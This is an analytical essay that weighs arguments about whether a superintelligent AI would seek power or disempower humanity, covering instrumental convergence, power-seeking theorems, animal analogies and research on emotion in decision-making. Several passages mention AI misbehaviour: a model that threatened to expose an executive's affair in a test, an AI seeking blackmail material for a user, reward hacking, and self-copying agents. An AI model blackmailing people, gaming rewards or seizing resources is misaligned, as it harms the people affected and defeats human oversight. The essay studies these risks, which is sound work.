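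Giving the machine a modest goal might not be enough to prevent conflict. Bostrom considers one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had counted correctly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the machine lost nothing by using the resources and had no better use for them, it would have no reason to stop. A goal to make 32 paperclips and then shut down, or to be 99% sure of having made them, would avoid this particular problem. The example concerns agents that maximise, and designers could try to build ones that accept a good enough result.

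Bostrom has other reservations about his own thesis. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence. If several powerful machines share the world, each has to consider how the others would react before it takes anything, and he says nobody fully understands how that would change the argument. He is most confident in his prediction about a single superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can easily get resources in space, and humans would also have the least power to object in that case.

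### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks these arguments move too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent would do. Power would plausibly be useful for many goals, but it is harder to show that intelligent agents would probably pursue it, and harder still to show that they would pursue so much of it that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Predictions of catastrophe need that last claim, but Thorstad finds that the arguments for them are mostly about whether power would be useful.

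He uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He is like the agent that turns down the 85 units because of the harm to the other side. Most people want some money, but few would commit serious crimes for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

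The obvious reply is that the machine might lack Thorstad's scruples. His example would offer no reassurance about an agent that gave human welfare no weight. Defenders of the argument point to ways training can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys for their own sake and collected them while ignoring the chests, much as the language model in the maze kept fetching a key after the researchers had removed the door.

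Thorstad accepts that training will often produce slightly wrong goals, but he says that nobody would expect a machine that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea to overthrow humanity. To support the prediction of catastrophe, the machine would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. He thinks the examples of wrong goals come mostly from very simple systems, while language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong.

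This is decent evidence that the model understood the instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do, because Thorstad asked about an imaginary plan and the model had nothing to gain or lose by its answer. The model that threatened to expose an executive's affair in the test Boudry discusses would probably also have said that blackmail was wrong if asked. Thorstad has shown that a slightly wrong goal is not enough to cause a catastrophe, but how large the errors left by training will be in much more capable systems is still an empirical question.

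Some researchers have tried to avoid that question by proving a theorem about goals in general. Thorstad examines a well-known attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places to stand, and it can stay in either place. Three different rewards are assigned at random, one to shutting down and one to each place in the room. The highest reward will be in the room two times out of three, so the agent is more likely to prefer entering the room to shutting down. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result: if one choice leaves open everything that another does, or an equivalent set of possibilities, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

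Thorstad first objects that staying switched on is far from disempowering humanity. He also shows that counting states can easily give a different answer. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with a hundred connected states in which the agent only counts sheep, and which it can never leave. If they assign rewards at random again, the highest reward will nearly always be in one of the sheep-counting states. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter those states and stay there. Thorstad leans towards concluding that the number of states is a bad guide to what an agent will do, rather than that the designers have found an easy way to make AI safe.

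He adds that training doesn't assign rewards at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two outcomes would make him a robber, but his upbringing and capacity to learn made that swap unlikely. Listing more crimes he could commit against her wouldn't make him more dangerous.

Defenders can answer that people have more practice at raising children than at raising superintelligences. That is a reason not to assume that training will work, but it doesn't make the theorem a forecast. The theorem describes what would suit most of a large set of possible goals, and a forecast needs evidence about the goals that training produces.

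### How strong the bias towards power is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that nobody knows anything about a superintelligence's desires. He treats them as a random draw from all possible desires and asks what the superintelligence would probably do.

Like Thorstad, he begins with the difference between having something and pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't going to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time to him and he might fail anyway. Some goals give no reason to pursue such things at all. A superintelligence that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time if it stopped to invent new technology or take over the dairy industry.

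Gallow then applies the expected-value rule from the worked example. If the machine has two actions to choose from, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. This holds even if the choice is between conquering the world and doing nothing, because for every desire that favours conquest there is an equally likely one that favours doing nothing.

When the machine has three or more actions to choose from, it is a little more likely to choose some than others. The value of an action with one certain outcome is the value the machine places on that outcome, which could be very good or very bad. The value of an action with many possible outcomes is their average, in which good and bad outcomes tend to cancel out. In Gallow's model, the spread of an action's possible values is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain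 outcome and √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, for a coin toss between two outcomes. An action with a wider spread is more likely to be the best or the worst option. In his example, the three actions have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

Gallow finds that a machine with random desires would slightly favour actions that leave less to chance. He also finds a bias towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom and Omohundro predict, and one towards actions that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. Staying alive could leave more to chance than shutting down if the machine was likely to disrupt everything around it. Killing off humanity would remove an obstacle, but it would also remove every choice that involved dealing with people.

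The weakest part of this analysis is the random draw. It gives a desire for some arbitrary arrangement of dust as much weight as a desire to cure cancer or make money, and companies are much more likely to build machines for the second kind of purpose. Ambitious human projects nearly always need energy, equipment and time, so the goals people actually give machines may favour gathering resources much more than random ones do. Gallow acknowledges that training a machine for a task would make it more likely to want to do it, but he sets this aside because he is testing an argument that doesn't depend on knowing the machine's goals. But if defenders use training to strengthen their case, they have to accept that it might also give the machine some concern for people.

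Another reply is that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence, so Gallow's reason for not becoming a billionaire wouldn't apply to it. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there would be few is making an assumption about the superintelligence's desires. He is right about downsides such as lost leisure. But a more capable machine would also be more likely to succeed, which depends on its abilities rather than its desires. In the worked example, a better chance of winning raises the value of seizing the resource for any agent that wants it.

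Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but thinks it may not help much with prediction. Often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. A laboratory would be more useful than an army to a machine that wanted to cure a disease, but perhaps less useful to one that wanted to hold territory. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because control over almost everything would include both the laboratory and the army, so the agent's exact goal would matter less.

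This makes the argument more persuasive for a superintelligence that could win easily than for the AI systems people use today, but it still doesn't show how far such a machine would go. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without trying to destroy every other state, since it may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. States also have armies to fear, and a superintelligence might not. But in the worked example, the agent that cared about the other side kept the peace even when it would have lost only 5 units by seizing. Even a modest concern for people could be enough to prevent conflict if the machine had little to gain by harming them.

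### Whether language models have goals of their own

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel thinks the whole debate is about the wrong kind of machine. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he starts with why living things pursue anything. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself from food and energy or it dies. Evolution gave it ways to tell what helps from what harms before it is too late. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Over billions of years, these mechanisms multiplied into the huge and often inconsistent collection of values that people have.

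A language model doesn't keep itself going in this way. Data centre staff and equipment supply its electricity, and it would stop if the power failed. Users give it its goals and developers select it for usefulness, so Heylighen expects it to be submissive and even sycophantic, with no wish to dominate anyone. He also sees no reason to think it could suffer, since it has no life of its own that a prompt could threaten. If it writes that a conversation has upset it, the only trace is in the text of that conversation, and deleting the text would remove the trace.

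Yudkowsky and Soares could accept nearly all of this account of drives, because their coffee robot has no drive to survive either. It gets its goal from whoever wants the coffee. Heylighen also concedes that an AI can form goals of its own in the service of the one a user gives it. In his example, a user who is about to lose his job asks an AI for help, and the AI looks for incriminating evidence with which to blackmail the boss. He thinks developers can prevent obvious cases like this with guardrails, meaning training that teaches a model to refuse, but he admits that users might get round them. So an AI without drives of its own would lack one source of conflict, but it could still harm people while doing what someone asked.

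His second argument is that language models learn human values along with human knowledge, because they learn to predict what people write. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will write that it is wrong or evil, because people almost always write something like that. Asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will suggest steel and machinery. He puts the probability that it will suggest using human flesh at zero, because sensible people suggest nothing like that. He therefore denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, since they use values and knowledge together to find good answers.

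Heylighen has a point that a machine that learned from human writing is not a random draw from all possible minds, whereas Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible. But people also write about fraud, revenge and war, so a model trained on their writing can continue a crime story as well as complete a moral sentence. Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to use a method that earns a reward, even if few human authors would have suggested it. Heylighen himself describes this problem, which he calls reward hacking: an AI finds a loophole that scores well without achieving what its designers wanted. Values learned from human writing make some bizarre plans less likely, but nobody has shown that these values would survive every later stage of training or outweigh a strong reward.

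Heylighen's most ambitious argument uses the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possible consequences are worth considering. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so 60 turns allow about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could examine them all, so an intelligent system needs some way of ignoring nearly everything. Living things do this through values, which direct their attention to what matters. Heylighen concludes that a machine with a single overriding goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities. It could never list all the obstacles to making paperclips, which would include termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, let alone remove them.

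Chess doesn't support Heylighen's argument well. Nobody can examine 10⁸⁸ games, but chess programs still beat the best human players because they only have to find better moves than their opponents, not the best possible moves. Similarly, a machine with the goal of making paperclips wouldn't have to deal with every termite. It could start with whatever was most likely to stop it, such as a person about to switch it off. Heylighen also says that problem-solvers use rules of thumb to cope with too many possibilities. "Get more energy" and "don't let anyone turn you off" are rules of thumb that would work for many tasks, so the frame problem might lead a machine to pursue convergent goals rather than prevent it from doing so.

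His argument counts against the idea that a machine could foresee everything and execute a perfect plan. He adds that more computing power brings diminishing returns when the future depends on weather, markets and human behaviour, because no amount of thought can replace missing information. A superintelligence would presumably make mistakes, and people might be able to exploit them. This should lower estimates of its chance of winning a fight, but even without perfect foresight, an agent with a 90% chance of success would still seize the resource when it has little to lose by trying.

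Heylighen is also more worried about future systems than present ones. He warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because those best at spreading would become the most common, whether or not they were useful to people. They might then evolve their own values and compete with humans for electricity.

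## The view that AI would treat humans as humans treat other animals

The comparison with animals is based on history, unlike the case for instrumental convergence, which starts from what goals would lead a machine to do. Humans have already become much more intelligent than other species, and their treatment of other animals is the only example of what can follow.

### Gorillas and anthills

Humans are weaker than gorillas and slower than horses, but they decide what happens to both, apparently because they are more intelligent. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans, so by the same pattern it would decide what happens to them.

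In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019), according to a review from the Cato Institute. Campanella (2024) writes in *Which AI Risks Matter?* that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line by pure chance about ten million years ago, whereas AI developers would be producing something more intelligent than themselves on purpose.

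Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the problem as how to keep control forever over machines more powerful than the people who built them. He traces the worry to a 1951 lecture in which the mathematician Alan Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

An AI might not need to be much more intelligent than humans to treat them as they treat other animals. In *Omens*, an essay for Aeon, Andersen quotes Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who called the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "tiny". Armstrong pointed out that there were nevertheless seven billion humans, while chimpanzees were an endangered species.

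*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) challenges the standard explanation that humans dominate because of their intelligence. Even that explanation includes language and a culture that accumulates over generations, and the timing suggests that these matter a great deal. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. The most dramatic changes came after people took up farming. People who lived just before then were presumably about as clever as people today, so humans also needed knowledge, tools and a larger population to gain control of the planet. A superintelligence could start with most of humanity's written knowledge, but it would still have to get the tools.

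The comparison with ants goes back at least to *Omens*, which Andersen wrote while Bostrom was still drafting his book. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, told Andersen that a superintelligence might tear the Earth apart to make solar panels without considering human interests, just as builders don't consider ant colonies or root systems. The physicist Stephen Hawking brought the comparison to a much larger audience in a 2015 question session on Reddit, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. He wrote that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't have to hate ants to flood an anthill. He repeated the example in his last book, and the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes the passage.

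The gorilla and ant comparisons support different claims. Bostrom's gorilla comparison is about who would decide what happens to humans, and it would still hold if the machine kept them in a comfortable reserve and protected them from disease. Dewey and Hawking, who use ants, also make a claim about what the machine would decide, and that claim depends on the machine being indifferent to humans. Someone could accept that humans would depend on a superintelligence as gorillas depend on people and still expect it to treat humans well.

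### Seven ways to be treated like an animal

People treat animals in so many ways that saying an AI would treat humans "like animals" is hardly a prediction. It could mean at least seven things, each of which has happened to a real species.

- Some animals are obstacles. Nearly two-thirds of the mollusc species around deep-sea hot springs are threatened, according to Artensterben, a website about extinction. Nobody has anything against these snails and mussels, but mining companies are interested in the metals around them.
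- Some are pests. The government of Mauritius culled the Mauritian flying fox, a large bat that eats fruit in orchards. The species is now Endangered as a result, Discover Wildlife reports.
- Some are livestock, above all chickens, which people kill in greater numbers than any other land animal.
- Some are workers. Horses pulled ploughs, carts and buses until engines could do it more cheaply.
- Some are pets. The world's dogs, counting strays, weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals put together.
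- Some are protected species. Hunters had wiped out the Arabian oryx in the wild by the early 1970s, but conservationists bred it in captivity and released it. Euronews' *How sei whales and Arabian oryx came back from the brink* (2026) covers its recovery.
- Most are ignored. Hardly anyone has ever made a decision about plankton.

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) also warns that an AI might experiment on humans, or "domesticate" them by manipulating what they want or restricting their freedom. Domesticated people might be well fed and content.

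A species can also move from one group to another. A rabbit may be a pet, a pest, a meal or a laboratory animal, depending on who is dealing with it. The deep-sea molluscs used to be in the same group as the plankton because nobody thought about them. They moved because people began to want the metals nearby, not because people came to dislike them. An ignored party is therefore safe only while the more powerful party wants nothing from the place where it lives.

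### The record so far

Raising livestock affects more land animals than anything else people do. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses figures from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, puts the number of land animals slaughtered in 2024 at 87.9 billion, more than ten for every person alive. The total rose by 1.85% in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. It excludes fish, which governments count by weight. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* points out that the UN figures also omit the male chicks killed by the egg industry.

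Livestock have also come to outweigh wild mammals. Humans now make up 36% of the world's mammals by weight, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Since then, the weight of wild mammals has more than halved, while that of humans and their domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. The older figures rest on limited data, but the change is too large for errors in them to matter much.

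The International Union for Conservation of Nature keeps the Red List, the main international record of species at risk. It now includes 50,633 threatened species, or 28% of those assessed, up from 40,084 in 2021, according to the Serbian news report *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026). The list itself has also grown, so the increase is less alarming than it looks. An earlier edition had 47,187 threatened species out of 169,420, also about 28%, according to IUCN NL's *First 1,000 fungi on IUCN Red List reveal growing threats*.

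Governments have put roughly a sixth of the world's land under some kind of protection. Livestock production takes up more than a quarter, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*.

Horses fared differently from both cattle and wild animals. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, their numbers fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910, after cars took over their work.

Chickens are by far the most numerous of these animals, but few people would want to change places with one. A species can survive even if its members have bad lives, so a superintelligence might keep humans in existence without giving them good lives.

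### What decides an animal's fate, and what an emotionless mind would keep

Usefulness protects animals only in the numbers and conditions that suit their users. Farmers have a commercial reason to keep chickens alive only until they reach slaughter weight. Horses were useful for thousands of years, but within a few decades their owners stopped needing most of them. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the number of horses would have fallen even more steeply if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride.

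A machine without emotions could reason in the same way about the people who maintained its power stations. How it treated them would then depend on how much it cost to replace them with robots.

How people treat an animal also depends on how much they give up by sparing it. Most countries stopped commercial whaling under a moratorium that took effect in 1986, by which time whale oil had long had substitutes. Sparing a forest that farmers want to clear is much harder. An emotionless machine would also weigh what it gives up, but having little to give up only removes a reason for harm. Someone who can step round a beetle without slowing down will still sometimes tread on it unless they have at least a slight preference for avoiding it.

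People's concern for other animals often comes from affection, which they distribute very unevenly. Many people eat pork several times a week but would be horrified to eat a dog. Farmed pigs now weigh as much as all the world's whales, dolphins, seals and sea otters combined, yet they get much less sympathy. Andersen describes empathy as a built-in impulse that limits what people are willing to do to get what they want, and he argues that it isn't an essential part of intelligence. A mind without empathy would lack that limit, but it could still have a final goal that included human welfare. Such a goal might even protect people more consistently than affection protects animals, because it wouldn't depend on whether people had appealing faces.

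Laws can protect animals from people who feel nothing for them. A whaler who is indifferent to whales may still obey a ban because he doesn't want to lose his boat. A machine without emotions could also obey a law to avoid a penalty, if someone could enforce it. But the whaling ban exists because people who cared about whales had enough power to impose it on people who didn't. Whales couldn't have written the ban and can't enforce it. If humans were in the whales' position, they would need protectors, such as other AI systems that gave weight to human welfare and were strong enough to restrain those that didn't.

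Most of the seven fates therefore do not require emotion. A machine that felt nothing could still clear people out of the way, exterminate them as pests, farm them, employ them or ignore them. Only being kept as a pet or protected as a species depends on somebody caring, and those are the two fates most people would choose. This is the main reason to take the animal comparison more seriously for an emotionless machine than for an emotional one.

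A machine without pride, fear or a taste for spectacle would also lack the motives for some human cruelty, such as killing bulls for entertainment, shooting lions for trophies and crushing harmless spiders out of fear. But these motives account for a very small part of the killing, since the 87.9 billion animals died because people wanted to eat or sell them.

The journalist Marina Bolotnikova asks whether humans would have any right to complain if AI treated them as they treat animals. In a Vox essay quoted by TIME, she writes that people justify caging, mutilating and killing animals by their supposedly superior intellect. If that were a good justification, a superintelligence could use it to justify doing the same to humans. beSpacific's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?*, which reprints part of her essay, includes a remark by the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn that when machines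 seem clever, people reassure themselves by insisting that what really matters is the ability to feel and perceive. Animals have that ability, but it has not protected them.

This view is a serious challenge to how people treat animals, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a machine would do. People look for justifications partly because they would otherwise feel guilty, and an indifferent machine wouldn't need any.

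### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

History can also support a more hopeful prediction. The abundance argument relies on an essay that divides settled relations between species into mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference. The essay's author concludes that AGI would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, even if its goals differed from theirs.

To illustrate mutual benefit, the author imagines intelligent bees in 10,000 BC who worry that humans will one day be powerful enough to wipe them out. Humans do gain that power, but they also learn that bees pollinate crops, which gives them a selfish reason to look after the bees. The relationship works even though bees sting and humans could destroy their nests. Humans might be similarly useful to a machine. If it wanted to collect a rare orchid, for instance, it could build an army of robots to search for the flower, or it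 could pay people to pick it.

Jellyfish illustrate avoidance. They hurt swimmers, and people could probably kill a great many of them, but swimming somewhere else is easier. Plankton illustrate indifference, which the author thinks is the most common relationship between species and perhaps the most likely one between humans and a very advanced AI.

The obvious objection is that a superintelligence would be much better at killing people than people are at killing jellyfish. The author replies that it would also be better at avoiding people and finding ways to cooperate with them, so its greater ability is no reason to expect a change in how often each outcome occurs.

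That reply is right that power alone doesn't settle the matter. But having no reason to expect a change in one direction isn't evidence that nothing will change. Since the 1850s, people have become better able both to harm wild animals and to leave them alone. They can grow more food on a given area of land, and they no longer need whale oil for lamps. Yet the total weight of wild mammals has more than halved. Marine mammals have recovered moderately in recent decades, after most countries stopped whaling, which suggests that greater ability can help animals when powerful people want it to.

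The example of bees is also less reassuring when compared with that of horses. People valued both for their work, but engineers found a cheaper replacement for horses. Bees are secure as long as nobody invents a better pollinator. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at inventing replacements, so it could value humans for their work for some years and then replace them.

The author accepts that some forms of mutual benefit would look like domestication, but suggests that this needn't be a catastrophe, since Bengal cats no longer have to hunt for their food. But chickens are also domesticated, and there are far more of them. The conclusion depends mostly on which animal is chosen, as it does when people who fear AI compare humans to ants.

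The argument also depends on how one counts. If each species counts once, disaster is rare. *Circling the drain* reports that slightly under 700 vertebrate species, about 1% of those known, have been recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the past 520 years. Many other losses, especially of small invertebrates, have surely gone unrecorded, but most species that humans have encountered still exist.

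But survival is a very low standard. Greenspoon and colleagues report that about 2% of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, while the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%. Counting extinctions misses nearly all of that loss. If the human population fell by 80%, as the horse population did, more than six billion people would be gone, but the species would still have survived. The horse population presumably fell in part because owners bred fewer foals, and a human decline of that kind would be much less terrible than a massacre, but it would still be strange to call it a peaceful settlement.

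Most of the damage to wild species has been a side effect of human activity. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* attributes the global decline in biodiversity mainly to changes in land use, along with other human impacts. A farmer who clears a forest to graze cattle usually wants grass and doesn't intend to wipe out a species of frog. The hopeful essay concedes that this kind of indifference has left many rainforest species considerably worse off.

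The harm can also happen in a way that nobody considered. In 1935, people brought cane toads to Australia to eat the beetles in sugar cane fields. The toads are poisonous, and native predators that try to eat them die. Discover Wildlife reports that a lizard called Mitchell's water monitor has declined by 97% in some areas. The people who released the toads did not mean to harm the lizard and may never have heard of it. A superintelligence would foresee more consequences than they did, but it would change its plans only if it gave those consequences some weight.

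Sometimes people don't notice that a species has gone extinct. Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition of the Red List confirmed the extinction of five marsupials. According to Artensterben, many of the species newly listed as extinct in that update had disappeared decades earlier.

The strength of the hopeful prediction therefore depends on which animals humans would most resemble. Plankton and jellyfish live mostly where people want very little. Humans occupy land, run mines and power stations, and use a lot of energy, and a machine starting on Earth might want all of these for itself. They might also try to switch it off, which would make them hard to ignore. In these respects they are more like the large wild mammals that shared land with farmers. Our World in Data estimates that the total weight of wild mammals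 has fallen by roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years.

The plankton comparison would fit better if the machine's goals needed little from the physical world. The hopeful essay describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to make its own kind of art or to master Go, and people might hardly notice such a machine. But if it always wanted to play Go a little better, it would have the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to take more computers and energy.

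## Whether pursuing a goal requires emotion

A machine that wanted nothing would have no reason to take anyone's land or to stop anyone from switching it off. Shermer thinks a machine without feelings would want nothing, a view also found in the Slate article. The best evidence for it comes from people whose brain injuries dulled their emotions but left their reasoning largely intact.

### Reasoning well and choosing badly

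The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed his theory of emotion after studying a patient he called Elliot, according to Psychiatric Times' *Antonio Damasio’s Descartes’ Error*. Elliot was an intelligent, successful professional until he developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it, but his frontal lobes remained damaged. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) reports that Elliot, known in medical papers as EVR, was happily married with two children and a leader in his community before the operation. Afterwards his personality changed and he lost his respect for social conventions.

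In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio writes that Elliot could still reason. He did well on intelligence tests, and could list several ways of handling a social problem and predict the result of each. But he got stuck on trivial choices at work, lost his job and his marriage, and put his savings into a business that failed. He felt almost no emotion when he saw pictures of burning houses and drowning people.

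Discover's *thinking faster* retells Damasio's story of a patient who had to pick one of two dates for his next appointment. He spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, then agreed at once when Damasio suggested the second. His lack of emotion didn't help him choose a date, but it had helped him drive to the laboratory on icy roads earlier. According to Damasio's book, he steered calmly across a patch of ice where another driver had braked in panic and skidded.

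Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose a woman once lent money to a cousin who never repaid it, and she felt sick when she realised. Her brain links that reaction with lending to him. When he asks again, imagining saying yes brings back part of the reaction before she has calculated anything, and she drops the idea. A good experience would have made the idea more attractive. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) quotes Damasio's description of a bad marker as an "alarm bell" and a good one as a "beacon of incentive". The brain can imitate the bodily reaction without involving the body, and a marker can work without the person noticing.

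Someone without markers would have to compare every option by calculation, as the man with the diary did. Heylighen argues that a machine with a single goal would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because of the frame problem.

Damasio (1994), in *Descartes' Error and the Future of Human Life*, accepts that too much emotion can make people irrational, but argues that "no emotion at all is an even greater problem". He doesn't think, however, that emotions make people's decisions for them.

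If this were true of machines, a superintelligence without emotions might make poor plans or never settle on one, but that would not necessarily make it safe. Damasio writes that his patients' decisions often harmed other people as well as themselves, and he describes sociopaths as intelligent people who also lack normal emotional processing. Elliot also kept pursuing goals. He went into business and remarried, though both went badly.

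### The card game

Damasio's group designed the Iowa Gambling Task to measure this problem. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. Players don't know the payoffs or how long the game will last. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payoffs card by card, and they come to this:

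| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | $250 loss |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | $250 gain |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | $250 gain |

The researchers measured how much players' skin sweated in the five seconds before each choice. Healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks, and to avoid those decks, while still telling the researchers they didn't know what was going on. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th.

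Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, didn't sweat more before choosing from the bad decks. They kept choosing from them, and several did so even after working out which decks were bad. Bechara and his colleagues concluded that knowing the right choice isn't enough to make someone choose it.

The earlier study asked players only open questions about the game, which was a weak way to find out what they knew. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) gave 20 students the same game with more specific questions. The students had to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the one they would choose if they could use only one for the rest of the game. At the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most could already identify a deck that had done well so far.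 Their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their choices did. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice, so an unconscious signal isn't needed to explain how healthy players succeed. Maia and McClelland didn't measure sweating or test patients, and they say their findings don't prove the hypothesis wrong.

Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis had always concerned whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of what players know, and that their patients chose badly even when they knew better. They also thought the gap between the students' knowledge and their choices showed that people need emotion as well as knowledge to choose well. Maia and McClelland (2005) explained the gap more simply, saying that players who aren't sure about the decks have good reason to keep trying them all. They added that by the 50th card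 at least 80% of their students knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. The original study had found no statistically significant difference in sweating before about that point.

The patients may also have done badly because they had trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. Deck B pays $100 a card for a long run before its first $1,250 penalty, so the bad decks look best at the start. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues argue that the signal to stop is itself emotional. But Maia and McClelland point out that the damaged area connects directly to the striatum, a region that helps select actions, so the signal may not have to pass through the body.

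It isn't clear what the sweating measures, either. In the original game, the payoffs from the bad decks also varied more than those from the good decks. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks' payoffs varied more, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks but still preferred them.

Later research gives the hypothesis only weak support. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of healthy players. Across 15 studies, the correlation between sweating before a choice and playing well was 0.22, which would account for about 5% of the variation in players' results. Across eight studies, players sweated slightly more before bad decks than before good ones, an effect of 0.10. By far the largest differences came from two studies of 12 people each. Simonovic and colleagues think studies that found no difference may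 have gone unpublished. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) used a task in which the odds changed over time, and several of its tests failed to support the hypothesis.

People with less emotion sometimes make better decisions. In a 2005 experiment by Baba Shiv, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. The bet returned $1.25 on average, so someone who wanted as much money as possible should have bet every time. Healthy players bet in 58% of rounds, and people with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in 84%. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) also reports more rational choices after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

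The studies of patients are good evidence that human brains use some of the same areas for emotion and for decisions. They are much weaker evidence that every possible decision-maker needs emotion, because a different design may not need the same parts, just as a diesel engine runs without the spark plugs that a petrol engine needs.

### Mitchell's argument against "pure rationality"

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" that can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's thinking and goals. She writes that human intelligence seems to be a closely connected system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and she doubts that anyone could remove one part and keep the rest.

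She directs this criticism at Bostrom's paperclip machine and at Russell's example of a machine that is given the job of restoring the climate and decides to reduce the human population to zero. She argues that both stories assume a machine could be superintelligent without basic common sense.

But psychologists and neuroscientists study humans and other animals, so they would be unlikely to come across a mind without emotions even if one were possible. Mitchell herself says it is an open question how far emotion can be separated from the rest of human thinking. AI systems have much more common sense now than in 2021, although most have no body. This weakens her argument that intelligence depends on a body. It weakens her argument about emotion less, because language models got much of their common sense from the writing of people who had emotions.

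### Purpose as feedback

People who think goals don't require emotion can point to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if it is directed at some final state, such as contact with a target. By their definition, the behaviour of a torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful. The torpedo detects how far it is off course, and this error causes it to correct its path, a process engineers call negative feedback. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful, even though someone built the clock for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed at any final state.

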